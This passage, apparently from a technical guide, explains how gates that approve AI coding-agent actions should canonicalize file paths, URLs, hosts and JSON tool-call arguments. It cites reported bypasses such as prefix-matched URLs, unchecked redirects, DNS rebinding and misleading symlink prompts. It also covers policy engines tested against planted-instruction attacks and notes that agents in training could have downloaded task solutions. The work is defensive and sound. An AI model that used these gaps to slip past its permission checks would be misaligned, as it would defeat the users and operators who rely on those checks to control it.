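| Cursor | Fixed in June 2026 |
| Augment | Acknowledged the report, no fix yet |
| Windsurf | Acknowledged the report, no fix yet |
| Claude Code | Rejected the report as outside the threat model |

Anthropic argued that the user had confirmed trust in the folder at the start of the session and had then approved the edit. Wiz replied that consent means little if the prompt names the wrong file. Anthropic later told Wiz that a warning about symbolic links had shipped in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. Wiz's results list the later version 2.1.42 as affected, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's account unless the warning didn't cover the case Wiz tested. Wiz agrees that versions from 2.1.173 onward resolve links and warn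 before writing to sensitive files.

The argument resumed in November. A researcher found that Claude Code's extension for the VS Code editor still showed only a symbolic link's path inside the project, while the command-line version showed the link's real destination, according to 송 (2026), *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘*, a report on the Korean news site Wikitree. Anthropic reportedly answered that the prompt is a sufficient safeguard and that its details aren't part of the security control. The researcher asked why Claude Code prompts about symbolic links at all if trusting a folder includes trusting its links.

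This is easy to fix in a new gate because the canonical record already contains the resolved path. The prompt can display that path with a warning that it lies outside the project. Wiz recommends doing both, and also recommends that an assistant never write to disk before the user has approved. Until the extension changes, the researcher advises users to run `realpath`, a program that resolves links, on the displayed path before they approve.

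### Programs that run the project's code

For `grep`, a complete record describes nearly everything the command does. For `npm test`, the gate can resolve the program, options and working folder, but these reveal little about what will run, because `npm` reads the command to run from the project's `package.json` file. Similarly, `pytest` runs the project's Python tests, and `make` runs the commands in its build file. All three can open files and contact other machines that don't appear on the command line.

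For this reason, Li's guarantees about which files a command can write exclude `npm`, `pytest` and `make`, even though a policy may allow them. Git is partly affected too, because it can run hooks, which are programs stored with a repository. Claude Code therefore asks for approval when a `cd` into another folder comes before a `git` command.

For `npm test`, the gate could read `package.json` and check the command it finds there, but that command usually starts a test tool that loads the project's code. The agent may have just written some of that code, using edits the policy allowed. An agent that can edit and run the tests can run any program it can write, so the record for `npm test` should list its effects as unknown. A developer who allows the command without a prompt relies on the sandbox to limit what the tests can reach.

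## Comparing URLs by destination

A rule about network access has to cover where a request goes as well as which program sends it. Suppose a developer allows an agent to fetch pages from `docs.example.com`, and the agent requests `HTTP://Docs.Example.COM:80/a/../b`. The request goes to the permitted server, but a raw-text search for `http://docs.example.com/` finds no match. A gate can avoid this by splitting the URL into its parts and normalizing each one.

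### The parts of a URL

The internet standard for URL syntax, usually known as RFC 3986, comes from Berners-Lee (2005), in *URI Generic Syntax*. Under its rules, `https://ana@docs.example.com:8443/guide/setup?lang=en#linux` divides like this:

| Part | In the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | The protocol to use |
| User information | `ana` | An optional user name for the server |
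| Host | `docs.example.com` | The server to contact |
| Port | `8443` | A numbered entry point on that server |
| Path | `/guide/setup` | The resource to fetch |
| Query | `lang=en` | Further input for the server |
| Fragment | `linux` | A place within the result, which the client doesn't send |

The right-hand end of a host name determines who controls it. The owner of `example.com` decides which names exist under it, but the owner of any other domain can create a longer name that begins with `example.com`. Checking the start of the text therefore means checking the part that a stranger can choose most freely.

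WebFetch, Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages, once had this fault. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026), versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111 tested only whether an address started with the name of a trusted site, so Claude Code could contact an attacker's server without asking the user. The fix for this kind of error is to parse the URL and compare the whole host, or a suffix that begins at a dot.

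Parsing the URL incorrectly can be just as harmful. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025) records that browser-use, a library that lets agents operate a web browser, mishandled the user information before the host when checking a URL against the allowed domains. Version 0.1.45 fixed the fault. Checkmarx's *Use of Non-Canonical URL Paths for Authorization Decisions* places it in a wider class of faults, where software makes access decisions as if every URL were already canonical. A gate rarely needs to accept user information. The egress guard in *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, rejects any URL that contains credentials.

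A gate has to compare URL paths by whole segments, as with folders on a disk, so that `/foobar` doesn't count as part of `/foo`. WHATWG's *URL*, the standard that most browsers follow, defines such a comparison but advises against basing security decisions on it and recommends using the origin (scheme, host and port) instead. The client determines the origin before it sends anything, but each server can interpret paths in its own way, as the faults in Microsoft's IIS showed.

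### Reducing a URL to its normal form

The developer's example takes four steps:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Put the scheme in lower case | `http://Docs.Example.COM:80/a/../b` |
| Put the host in lower case | `http://docs.example.com:80/a/../b` |
| Remove the scheme's default port | `http://docs.example.com/a/../b` |
| Resolve the dot segments | `http://docs.example.com/b` |

The gate keeps the path's letter case because a server may treat `/b` and `/B` as different pages. It drops port 80 only because that is the default for `http`. With `https`, whose default is 443, it would have to keep port 80. Resolving `/a/../b` is easier than resolving a file path, since a URL has no symbolic links to follow and the client can cancel `a` against `..` from the text alone.

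Percent-encoding needs more caution. `%7E` is another spelling of `~`, and RFC 3986 lets a program decode it at any time, along with encoded letters, digits, hyphens, periods and underscores. A slash is different because it separates segments. `/files/a%2Fb` has two segments and `/files/a/b` has three, so a gate that decodes the slash before splitting the path checks a different path. RFC 3986 therefore requires programs to split a URL into its parts before decoding them.

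A dot at the end of a host name marks the name as complete, so the computer doesn't try adding a local suffix. `docs.example.com.` and `docs.example.com` normally lead to the same server, but WHATWG treats them as different hosts. If a gate keeps the dot, a deny rule for one spelling misses the other. Claude Code removes the dot from both the rule and the request.

The canonical form should use the ASCII equivalent of any host name with letters outside the basic Latin alphabet. Under the WHATWG standard, `faß.example` becomes `xn--fa-hia.example`. Software that follows the older conversion rules from 2003 produces `fass.example`, which may belong to someone else. *URL Interop*, a comparison of the two URL standards with real software, calls the situation "a total mess" and warns that some clients can end up at the wrong address. The ASCII form is also useful in an approval prompt because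 it distinguishes letters that look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic `a`.

Numeric addresses have several spellings as well. An IPv4 address is a single 32-bit number, and the familiar form a.b.c.d stands for

a × 256³ + b × 256² + c × 256 + d.

RFC 3986 allows an IPv4 address in a URL to be written only as four decimal numbers from 0 to 255, separated by dots. But it warns that the system routines many programs rely on also accept octal numbers, hexadecimal numbers and addresses with fewer than four numbers. A gate that blocks private addresses should convert the host to its numeric value and check whether that value lies in a forbidden range, because a text pattern would have to cover every way of writing each address.

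These steps are part of what RFC 3986 calls a comparison ladder, in which each rung recognizes more equivalent URLs but takes more work. Under the standard, a comparison should never treat two different URLs as the same, even if it misses some equivalent ones. This suits a browser's cache, where a missed match causes one extra download. It also suits allow rules, but not deny rules. Further normalization can't make a deny rule complete, because the owner of two domains can serve the same page from both.

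### Two standards and many parsers

The gate and the client that sends the request must also parse URLs the same way, and there are two standards to choose from.

| | RFC 3986 | WHATWG URL Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A grammar that text either matches or doesn't | A parser that produces a record of the parts |
| Normalization | Separate, optional steps | Mostly part of parsing |
| Slashes after a web address's scheme | Exactly two | Any number |
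| Backslashes in a web address | Not equivalent to slashes | Equivalent to slashes |
| Numeric IPv4 hosts | Four decimal numbers | Also octal, hexadecimal and shorter forms |
| `%7E` in a path | Equivalent to `~` | Stays distinct from `~` |
| A space in a path | Not allowed | Becomes `%20` |

Denicola (2026) reviewed a draft list of such differences for the WHATWG standard and argued that it should start with the contrast between a grammar and a parser. For a gate, this contrast affects malformed input, which a strict RFC 3986 parser rejects but a WHATWG parser often repairs before continuing. The WHATWG standard aims to make the RFC obsolete, but as Blok (2022) objected, the IETF, which publishes the RFCs, had not endorsed it.

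In practice, many parsers match neither standard. According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of parser discrepancies, they often try to follow both or follow obsolete RFCs. In *yoU aRe a Liar*, Ajmani, Koishybayev and Kapravelos ran 1,445 URLs from the test suites of widely used parsers through eight parsers and found 4,262 inconsistencies, 56% of which involved the scheme, host or port. Test suites collect odd cases, and one URL can account for several inconsistencies, so these figures don't show how often parsers disagree about ordinary URLs. But a gate also has to handle URLs that an attacker has chosen. In *Equivocal URLs*, Reynolds, Bates and Bailey (2022) found URLs that would send clients with different parsers to different hosts.

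*Don't mix URL parsers* (2022), by curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg, recommends using the same parser for the check and the request. curl is a common command-line download tool, and its library, libcurl, has let other programs use its URL parser since 2018. A gate that checks `curl` commands can therefore parse URLs as curl does, if their versions match. Two versions of the same parser can disagree because bugs get fixed between them. When Stenberg wrote the article, he had just fixed one in how curl handles percent-encoded host names.

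Agents complicate this because they reach the web through several clients. A fetch tool written in JavaScript probably follows the WHATWG standard, while a Python script may use a library with its own rules. If the gate can't share a client's parser, it can follow Stenberg's suggestion to parse the URL once and pass on the separated parts. Passing on a cleaned-up URL is less reliable because the WHATWG parser can produce text that a strict RFC 3986 parser rejects.

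A gate can also accept only URLs that different parsers are likely to read the same way, much as a subset parser does with Bash. The parser in the WHATWG standard records a validation error for many irregularities that it repairs, including backslashes, embedded credentials and unusual numeric addresses. The gate could escalate any URL that causes one. According to the draft that Denicola reviewed, software seldom reports these errors, so the builder may need to add the checks separately.

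### Claude Code's rules for fetching pages

Claude Code's WebFetch rules are an example of a policy on parsed hosts. Each rule contains a domain pattern, which Claude Code compares with the host of the requested URL, ignoring case.

| Rule | Matches | Doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` | `example.com` | `api.example.com` |
| `WebFetch(domain:*.example.com)` | `api.example.com`, `a.b.example.com` | `example.com` |
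| `WebFetch(domain:example.*)` | `example.org` | `example.other.com` |
| `WebFetch(domain:*)` | Every host | None |

A wildcard at the start of a pattern covers subdomains at any depth. Anywhere else, unless it is the whole pattern, it matches only the text between two dots. Anthropic explains that this keeps a wildcard at the end from matching domains an attacker could register. That protection is incomplete, since `example.*` still matches `example.org`, which someone else may own. An allow rule is safer if it gives the full domain and uses a wildcard only for subdomains.

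The rules don't depend on the scheme, port or path, so they are broader than rules on origins. A developer can't narrow them with a text pattern on WebFetch's URL field, because Claude Code ignores such a rule and shows a warning at startup. A domain rule also adds the domain to the sandbox's list of allowed or denied hosts, so allowing WebFetch to read a site can let sandboxed shell commands contact it too. To avoid this, a developer can allow WebFetch without a domain pattern, which leaves the sandbox's list unchanged but lets the tool fetch from any site.

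A reliable rule for a shell download tool is much harder to write. Anthropic warns in its documentation that patterns on command arguments are "fragile" and gives the example `Bash(curl http://github.com/ *)`, meant to restrict curl to GitHub. The pattern doesn't match if an option comes before the address, if the address uses `https`, if another site redirects to GitHub, or if a shell variable holds the address. It is also too broad, because its wildcard matches any arguments after the address, whatever they do.

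Anthropic suggests denying `curl`, `wget` and similar programs, and allowing WebFetch for chosen domains instead. A hook that checks the URLs in shell commands is another option. Because deny rules on programs are incomplete, Anthropic recommends adding the sandbox's list of permitted hosts when the restriction must hold.

### Redirects and changing addresses

A gate can parse a URL correctly and still approve a request that ends up at a different address. A server may answer with a redirect, which tells the client to fetch another URL, and many clients do so automatically. OSV's *GHSA-96ff-gc8g-wpvg* (2026) describes a fetch tool in the agent DeepSeek TUI that checked the address of the first URL but not of the redirect's target. This flaw allows server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a program send requests to machines that the attacker can't reach directly. Those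 machines may host an internal company service or a cloud provider's metadata service, which can return credentials.

The agent library praisonaiagents had a similar fault. Its developers turned off automatic redirects, and the library now checks each new target before following it, according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55523*. A gate with an allow list should check each target against its full policy, so that a redirect from a permitted host to an unlisted one causes a prompt or a refusal.

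Host names raise another problem because the domain's owner controls the numeric address that a client gets from the Domain Name System (DNS) before connecting. In June 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-vxgj-xg5c-p4h7* (2026) reported that a guard in praisonaiagents checked hosts written as numeric addresses but never looked up names, so any name that led to an internal address passed. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3535* notes that an earlier fix had let the guard recognize more numeric spellings, but this didn't help with names.

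Looking up the name during the check isn't enough if the client looks it up again when it connects. An attacker can change the answer between the two lookups, a technique known as DNS rebinding. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55524* describes this gap in praisonaiagents' crawling tool, which checked the result of one lookup and then passed the original URL to a library that did its own lookup.

The client can close the gap by looking up the name once, checking the address and connecting to that address. It must still verify the server's certificate against the original name. Alternatively, the network code can check the address when it connects. *enclawed* checks the URL's host first, then applies its list again in the functions that open connections.

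Pydantic AI, another library for building agents, combined several of these repairs after an SSRF fault in its download feature. The fault affected only applications that accept message history from outside users, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25580* (2026). OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2980* lists the changes:

- The library accepts only `http` and `https` URLs.
- It looks up the host before sending the request.
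- It blocks private and local addresses by default, and cloud metadata addresses always.
- It checks each redirect before following it, up to a maximum of ten.

OSV credits the lookup with preventing DNS rebinding, which is true only if the connection then uses the address that the library checked.

### Enforcing hosts in a proxy

These repairs work only for clients that contain them. *Connection Escrow* (2026) observes that a check in a tool or a harness has no effect on a child process that opens its own connection. Some programs also ignore the setting that directs them to a proxy, a server that makes connections on a client's behalf. To enforce a policy on every program, the operator has to block every route to the network except the one through the proxy.

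*Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents in restricted environments, does this with a firewall rule for the agent's user account that also covers child processes. The proxy allows 205 domains that developers commonly need and blocks everything else. As in WebFetch rules, a domain and its subdomains have separate entries.

Host names work better than addresses in such a list because a service's addresses change. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) therefore rejects purely address-based rules for external services. But the proxy still has to check that the connection matches the name. In *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), a design for running coding benchmarks safely, the proxy refuses an allowed name if it resolves to an internal address. It also refuses a connection if the TLS handshake, which sets up the encryption for `https`, names a different host.

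The point at which a policy applies determines what it can take into account:

| Where the check runs | What it can compare | What it can't determine |
|---|---|---|
| In the gate, before the request | The URL as written | Later redirects and the address actually used |
| At the system call that connects | The numeric address and port | The path, the method and usually the content |
| In a proxy without decryption | The host name and address | The path, method and content of an `https` request |
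| In a proxy with decryption | The full request | What the service does with it |

*AgentBouncer* (2026) combines two of these levels. At the system-call level, it allows connections only to the proxy and the local machine. The proxy then checks each request's URL, body and HTTP method, which distinguishes fetching a page from submitting data. To check `https` requests, a proxy has to decrypt them, so the agent's programs must trust its certificate. The proxy is therefore a sensitive component itself, because it can read passwords and other secrets in the traffic.

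*Avalon-M1* (2026), which covers the training of AI agents, describes a proxy that applies ordered rules on host, path and method and refuses requests by default. The proxy immediately gives a reason for each refusal, so a blocked tool fails without waiting. It can also record what a new policy would block without blocking anything, which would let a developer find false alarms before turning the policy on.

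Even a correctly identified host may relay data to or from places the policy was meant to exclude. The training environments in *Avalon-M1* included Go programming tasks that required agents to download packages. The public package server also offered later versions of the repositories the agents had to repair, so an agent could have downloaded the solution. A rule on the URL's path can separate those downloads from legitimate ones, which a host rule can't do because both come from the same server.

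The AI provider's own service can open a similar route. An agent needs this service to reach the model, but the service may also store files or run web searches, and those searches don't pass through the operator's proxy. *Who Grades the Agent?* sends model requests through a separate relay that by default forwards only requests for the model's output. The relay also adds the access key, so the agent never holds a key it could use elsewhere.

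## Comparing API and tool calls by their fields

Agents use many services through tools that take input in named fields. A calendar tool, for example, may take a title, a start time and a list of guests. The gate doesn't have to split a shell line for these calls, but it can still get a call wrong, because two programs can interpret the same fields differently and a service may accept several names for one file or person.

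### What a tool call contains

Many such tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool server publishes each tool's name, a description, and a schema that lists the parameters and their types. Schemas and calls are both in JSON, where an object is a set of names with values. To call a tool, the harness sends the server the tool's name and one object with the arguments. An invented file-sharing tool might receive this:

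```json
{
  "name": "share_file",
  "arguments": {
    "file": "Plans/Offsite agenda",
    "recipient": "ben@Example.com",
    "days": 7.0
  }
}
```

The call gives Ben access to an agenda for seven days. The model left out the tool's other two parameters. `role` defaults to `viewer`, and `notify`, which controls whether Ben gets an email, defaults to `true`.

The gate has to identify the tool before it checks any arguments. Tool names are unique only within one server, so two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. The Model Context Protocol suggests that clients distinguish such tools with a prefix other than the name a server gives itself, because two servers can choose the same name. Claude Code's allow rules accept a wildcard in an MCP tool's name only after the name of a specific server that the user configured. Its rules must also use a tool's canonical name. Anthropic gives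 the example of a tool displayed as Stop Task but named `TaskStop` in rules. A deny rule for the displayed name matches nothing, though Claude Code shows a warning at startup.

MCP also lets a server mark a parameter, such as a cloud region, for the client to copy into an HTTP header. Network equipment can then route the call without parsing its body. But the value now appears in two places, so a gate that bases its decision only on the header has to make sure the body contains the same value.

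### Where JSON parsers disagree

*The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (RFC 8259; Bray, 2017) recommends unique names within an object but doesn't require them. If an object has two fields called `role`, many parsers keep only the last one, some report an error, and others return both. If the gate and the server keep different ones, the gate checks a value that the server ignores. In October 2025 a reader objected that a parallel JSON standard, ECMA-404, has no such recommendation, but the objection was rejected a day later (RFC Editor, *RFC Errata*, 2025). Duplicate names are still valid JSON, so the gate has to reject them itself.

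Large whole numbers can also cause a mismatch. Most JSON software can store numbers in a 64-bit floating-point format, which is exact for whole numbers between −(2^53 − 1) and 2^53 − 1. Beyond that range, neighboring whole numbers can be rounded to the same value, so 9007199254740993 becomes 9007199254740992. If a service identifies accounts by such numbers, a gate that rounds them could apply one account's rule to another.

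Some servers convert between types as well. They may accept the text `"7"` where the schema calls for the number 7, which does no harm if the gate converts it too. The text `"false"` is riskier, because some programming languages treat any non-empty text as true.

*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (RFC 8785), by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a canonical form for JSON. It bars duplicate field names, removes the spaces between elements, sorts each object's fields and gives every number and string one spelling, so that two parties can compute the same digital signature for the same data. Because the scheme only standardizes how data is written, it doesn't determine what a service will do with that data.

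| Two versions | Same text under JCS? |
|---|---|
| `{"a":1,"b":2}` and `{"b":2,"a":1}` | Yes |
| `4.50` and `4.5` | Yes |
| `"\u0042"` and `"B"` | Yes |
| `"055"` and `"55"`, both meaning the number 55 | No |
| `"07:45:10Z"` and `"07:45:10.000Z"` | No |
| `é` as one character, and as `e` plus an accent | No |
| `["ana","ben"]` and `["ben","ana"]` | No |
| A field left out, and the same field set to its default | No |

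Whether the last five pairs make the same request depends on the tool, so the gate's builder has to decide field by field. For example, order rarely matters in a list of guests, but it does in a list of steps to carry out.

### One call from request to approval

Suppose Ana lets her agent share files from her `Plans` folder with colleagues, as viewers and for at most 14 days. The gate can check the example call in seven steps:

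1. Parse the text once. Every later step uses the resulting object.
2. Reject duplicate names. The parser has to do this, because most parsed objects no longer contain the duplicates and a schema check would miss them.
3. Validate the object against a closed schema, which permits only the listed fields. JSON Schema accepts `7.0` as a whole number, and the gate stores it as `7`.
4. Fill in the defaults for `role` and `notify`.
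5. Resolve the identifiers. The gate looks up the file's permanent ID and folder, and finds Ben's account in the staff directory.
6. Check the policy. The file is in `Plans`, Ben is a colleague, his role is `viewer`, and seven days is within the limit.
7. Send the server the validated object instead of the original text.

The arguments now look like this:

```json
{
  "days": 7,
  "file": "f_2093",
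  "notify": true,
  "recipient": "u_318",
  "role": "viewer"
}
```

The gate would have produced the same object if the model had listed the fields in another order, stated the role or used the file's ID.

The schema needs to be closed because JSON Schema permits unlisted fields by default. If the tool's maker adds a parameter that lets recipients reshare a file, an open schema would accept it even though Ana's policy has no rule for it. The Model Context Protocol recommends a closed schema for tools without parameters, but many of its other examples are open. A gate can close a simple schema by adding `"additionalProperties": false`, but that setting can reject valid calls if the schema combines several smaller ones, as the protocol now allows. JSON Schema provides the keyword `unevaluatedProperties` for such cases.

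Deleting an unknown field and sending the rest is not a safe alternative to refusing the call. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau et al., 2026) describes a tool proxy from the data company Redpanda. The proxy may remove a field from a write only if the service leaves the stored value unchanged when that field is missing. Otherwise, it must deny the call. The error message should name the field so that the model can correct the call.

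Filling in defaults isn't always safe either. Omitting a field usually means accepting the default when a tool creates something, but often means keeping the current value when a tool updates something. In the second case, inserting a default would overwrite the current value, so Millstone and colleagues forbid their write rules to add defaults. A gate should instead record the field as unchanged, and look up its current value if the policy depends on it. Where a default applies, sending it explicitly protects against a server whose real default differs from the documented one.

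Resolving a name to an ID can fail because some services let two files have the same name. If the lookup finds more than one file, the gate should escalate. Sending the ID instead of the name keeps the server from repeating the lookup and perhaps finding a different file. URLs and paths in fields need the same normalization as they do anywhere else.

### Rules on Claude Code's parameters

Claude Code lets users write deny and ask rules for individual parameters. For example, `Agent(model:opus)` applies when Claude Code starts a helper agent with the `model` parameter set to `opus`. Anthropic doesn't offer allow rules of this kind, on the grounds that one acceptable value doesn't make the whole call safe.

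Claude Code compares these rules with the literal value in the call, before any normalization, so a rule for the alias `opus` doesn't match a call that gives a full model ID. The rules also never match an omitted parameter, so even `Agent(model:*)`, which covers every explicit value, doesn't apply to a call that leaves `model` unset. A deny rule meant to keep helper agents off an expensive model therefore doesn't stop calls that name the model in another way or use it by default.

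Resolving aliases and filling in defaults before the check would close both gaps. Claude Code already does something similar for skills, which are saved instructions that the model can load. A deny rule for a skill applies no matter which of its names is used.

Each parameter rule in Claude Code can check only one top-level field. The rules exclude the field that holds a tool's main content, such as `command` in the shell tool, because a text pattern there would miss compound commands. On MCP tools, a parameter rule works only as a deny rule passed as a command-line option. Claude Code skips MCP parameter rules in settings files and lists them as invalid, but a user who overlooks that notice could believe a rule is in force.

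### Three languages for argument rules

Cedar is an open-source language from AWS for writing rules about who may do what to which resource. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that uses a gateway outside the agent to check its tool calls against Cedar policies. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the gateway generates a Cedar schema from the tools' definitions, in which each tool is an action and its arguments are typed fields that a policy can test.

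AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* shows a policy that lets one user, John, process refunds if

`context.input.amount < 500`.

The policy is supposed to allow refunds of $500 or less, but it refuses a refund of exactly $500. This mistake is on the safe side. Checking policies against a schema doesn't catch such errors, because the condition is valid.

Cedar denies every request that no rule permits, and one matching forbid rule overrides any number of permits. But according to Cedar's security guidance, Cedar ignores a rule if evaluating it causes an error. The blog One Cloud Please gives an example in which a forbid rule blocks requests to an administrative endpoint unless a field shows that they came from the administrators' network. For requests from elsewhere, the application omits the field instead of setting it to false. Reading the missing field causes an error, so Cedar skips the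 forbid rule, and a broader permit rule lets the request through.

As in Claude Code, a missing value disables the rule. To prevent this, the application can always supply the field, or the rule can first test whether it is present. Validating the policy against a schema also helps, because it finds misspelled types and comparisons between text and numbers before anyone relies on the policy. Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) identifies this as a limitation for agents whose permissions should depend on the order of their actions. The surrounding system would have to supply that history.

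*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses allow and forbid rules built on JSON Schema. In its example, an agent summarizes a user's email and posts the summary to Slack. One rule allows the posting tool only if the recipient is `alice`. No rule allows the tool that sends email, so Progent blocks an attempt to forward the inbox to an attacker. Progent puts the call's argument values directly into the rule's conditions, so if a service had several names for Alice, they would need to be canonicalized first.

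A language model writes Progent's rules for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Because planted text could influence those proposals, a solver compares the new rules with the old ones. Progent applies the new rules automatically only if they allow no calls that the old rules blocked. Any other change needs approval, as 6% of the updates did in the researchers' tests.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a trigger, a check and a response. One rule runs before a money transfer, checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user. Developers write the check as an ordinary function, so it can resolve names or consult a database, but a solver can't compare arbitrary functions the way it compares Progent's rules.

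| | Cedar | Progent | AgentSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule contains | A user, action and resource, with conditions | A tool, with conditions on its arguments | A trigger, checks and a response |
| Conditions can use | Typed comparisons, sets and `*` wildcards | Comparisons, lists and regular expressions | Any function |
| If no rule applies | Deny | Block | Proceed |

### How well the rules worked

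Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as good at their ordinary tasks. The tests automatically approved every broader policy. Most of the remaining ASB failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Rules that the researchers wrote by hand stopped all the ASB attacks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on the quality of its policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them.

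Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent risky instructions, and it wrote 422 programs. AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of them. Another 58 were in two categories where the programs turned out not to contain the intended fault. Excluding those, the rules caught 91%. The researchers wrote the rules from the benchmark's risk descriptions, so unfamiliar risks would probably be harder to catch. In a separate test with a household robot, AgentSpec stopped every hazardous task, while completion of safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

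The Redpanda proxy uses Cedar and also filters what a service returns. Millstone and colleagues tested it in 3,621 trials with four models and imitations of two business services, Jira and ServiceNow. They counted a failure when protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. The failure rate was 0.2% with the proxy, compared with 57.6% when agents had only written instructions to protect the data.

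With the proxy, the agents also fulfilled fewer requests, 60.9% instead of 79.1%, but some of the requests fulfilled without it had exposed protected information. The share of tasks completed both usefully and safely rose by 21.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.5 to 35.2. Four answers still contained a protected value that the agent had reconstructed without receiving it. All four researchers work for Redpanda, which runs a version of the proxy in production, but they released a simplified version that others can test.

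### Arguments that contain another language

A typed field can still contain a program. In one of the Model Context Protocol's examples, a database tool called `execute_sql` has one field for the region and another for the query. The schema specifies that the query is text, but not whether it reads one row or deletes a table. A gate that checks only the schema therefore has about as little information about what will run as one that receives only `bash fix.sh`.

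The gate can parse a query with the database's own grammar to find the kind of statement and the tables it names. It needs the right dialect and version, since databases extend SQL in different ways. PostgreSQL's parser is available as a separate library, so the gate doesn't have to imitate it. The gate can then accept a single query on approved tables and escalate everything else. But a query may call a stored function that changes data, or read a view that draws on other tables, so the gate has to look up functions and views in the database, much as it has to look up the program behind a command's name.

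Adding a restriction to someone else's query also requires parsing. Suppose an agent searches for issues with `status = open OR owner = ana`, and the policy limits it to one project. Appending `AND project = web` doesn't work, because `AND` normally binds more tightly than `OR`. The search would still return open issues from every project. The original condition needs parentheses:

`(status = open OR owner = ana) AND project = web`

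Millstone and colleagues require their proxy to deny the search if it can't combine the two conditions reliably.

Fixed operations avoid most of this work. Instead of accepting SQL, a tool can offer an operation such as `list_overdue_invoices`, with fields for the customer and the date. A developer writes its query once, with placeholders for the two values:

`SELECT id, amount FROM invoices WHERE customer = $1 AND due < $2`

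The database parses the query separately from the values, so nothing in a value can become part of the command. The gate can treat the call like any other set of fields. But the agent can run only the queries that someone has prepared. Placeholders also can't stand for table or column names, so a tool that lets the agent choose how to sort the results should offer a fixed list of columns.

With a restricted account, the database enforces the limits itself, however the agent phrases the query.

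| Method | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing with the database's grammar | The kind of statement and the tables it names | The effects of functions and views |
| Fixed operations | Everything except the listed values | Questions that nobody has prepared |
| Restricted account | The data and actions available to any query | Misuse of data that the account may read |

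The account is especially important for a tool described as read-only. A server can describe its own tools that way, but MCP requires clients to treat such descriptions as untrusted unless they trust the server. Searching queries for forbidden keywords has the usual faults of scanning raw text, and a query may be able to change the session's read-only setting. An account without write permission blocks writes without relying on either, provided that it also can't run functions with another user's rights. Cloud tools can similarly use a credential that permits only read operations. Neither kind of credential limits an agent to its current task, so an agent asked about one customer could still read every customer's records. The gate can prevent that by checking the customer field in a fixed operation.

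## Deciding whether to allow, ask or refuse

Once the gate has split a request and resolved the programs, files, hosts or fields in it, the policy can give each part its own verdict. The harness still needs a single verdict for the whole request, because it can't pass Bash only part of a command line.

### One verdict from several parts

If "allow" is the most lenient verdict, "ask" is stricter and "deny" is the strictest, the verdict on a line with n parts is

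verdict(line) = max(verdict(part 1), …, verdict(part n)).

For `cd docs && timeout 30 grep -n "TO DO" *.md > ../todo.txt`, a policy might allow `cd` and `grep` but require approval to overwrite an existing file, so the whole line needs approval. A part that no rule covers also has to count as "ask". If the gate ignored that part, an allowed command elsewhere in the line would be enough to let it run.

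OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, handles a patch to several files the same way. It refuses the patch if the policy denies any of the files. If none are denied but the policy requires approval for any of them, OpenCode asks the user.

Taking the maximum over a command's parts can't catch parts that are harmless alone but harmful together. Reading a customer list may be fine, and so may uploading a file, but uploading the customer list may not be. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A gate can have rules for particular combinations, but somebody has to think of each one. Claude Code, for example, asks before running a line that changes folder and then runs `git`.

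### Two rules for one command

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Codex applies the strictest rule that matches. For a single command, the two methods give the same result, because Claude Code's first match is also the strictest.

Other products order their rules differently. Suppose a developer allows all `git` commands but wants a prompt before `git push`, which sends changes to a server:

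| Product | How it chooses between matching rules | Verdict on `git push` |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Deny, then ask, then allow | Ask |
| Codex | The strictest rule | Ask |
| Docker's agent tool | Deny, then allow, then ask | Allow |
| OpenCode | The last rule in the list | Ask if the `git push` rule comes last, otherwise allow |

Docker's *Permissions* guide warns that an ask rule doesn't override a matching allow rule, so the developer has to narrow the allow rule instead. OpenCode applies the last matching rule, which makes it easy to write exceptions by putting a narrow rule after a broad one. But a broad rule added later overrides the narrow ones before it. Rules for a specific agent come after the global rules, so an agent's allow rule can override a global deny rule.

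In Claude Code and Codex, a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. Claude Code does allow limited exceptions for files, using a deny rule whose pattern starts with `!` to exempt the files it names from rules listed earlier. For example, a developer can block all `.env` files with `Read(*.env)` and then exempt one of them with `Read(!sample.env)`. The exception affects only rules from the same source, so a project's settings can't cancel a prohibition that a company's administrators set.

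### Checks that no rule should relax

A gate may return "ask" because no rule covers a command, or because a check has found a problem with it. An allow rule should remove the need to ask only in the first case. Claude Code makes this distinction for files that a command reads through `<`. If the file is outside the working folders, it asks unless an allow rule covers the file. If the file name contains a wildcard, or is a relative path that follows a `cd`, it asks even when an allow rule matches, presumably because it can't determine which file the shell will open.

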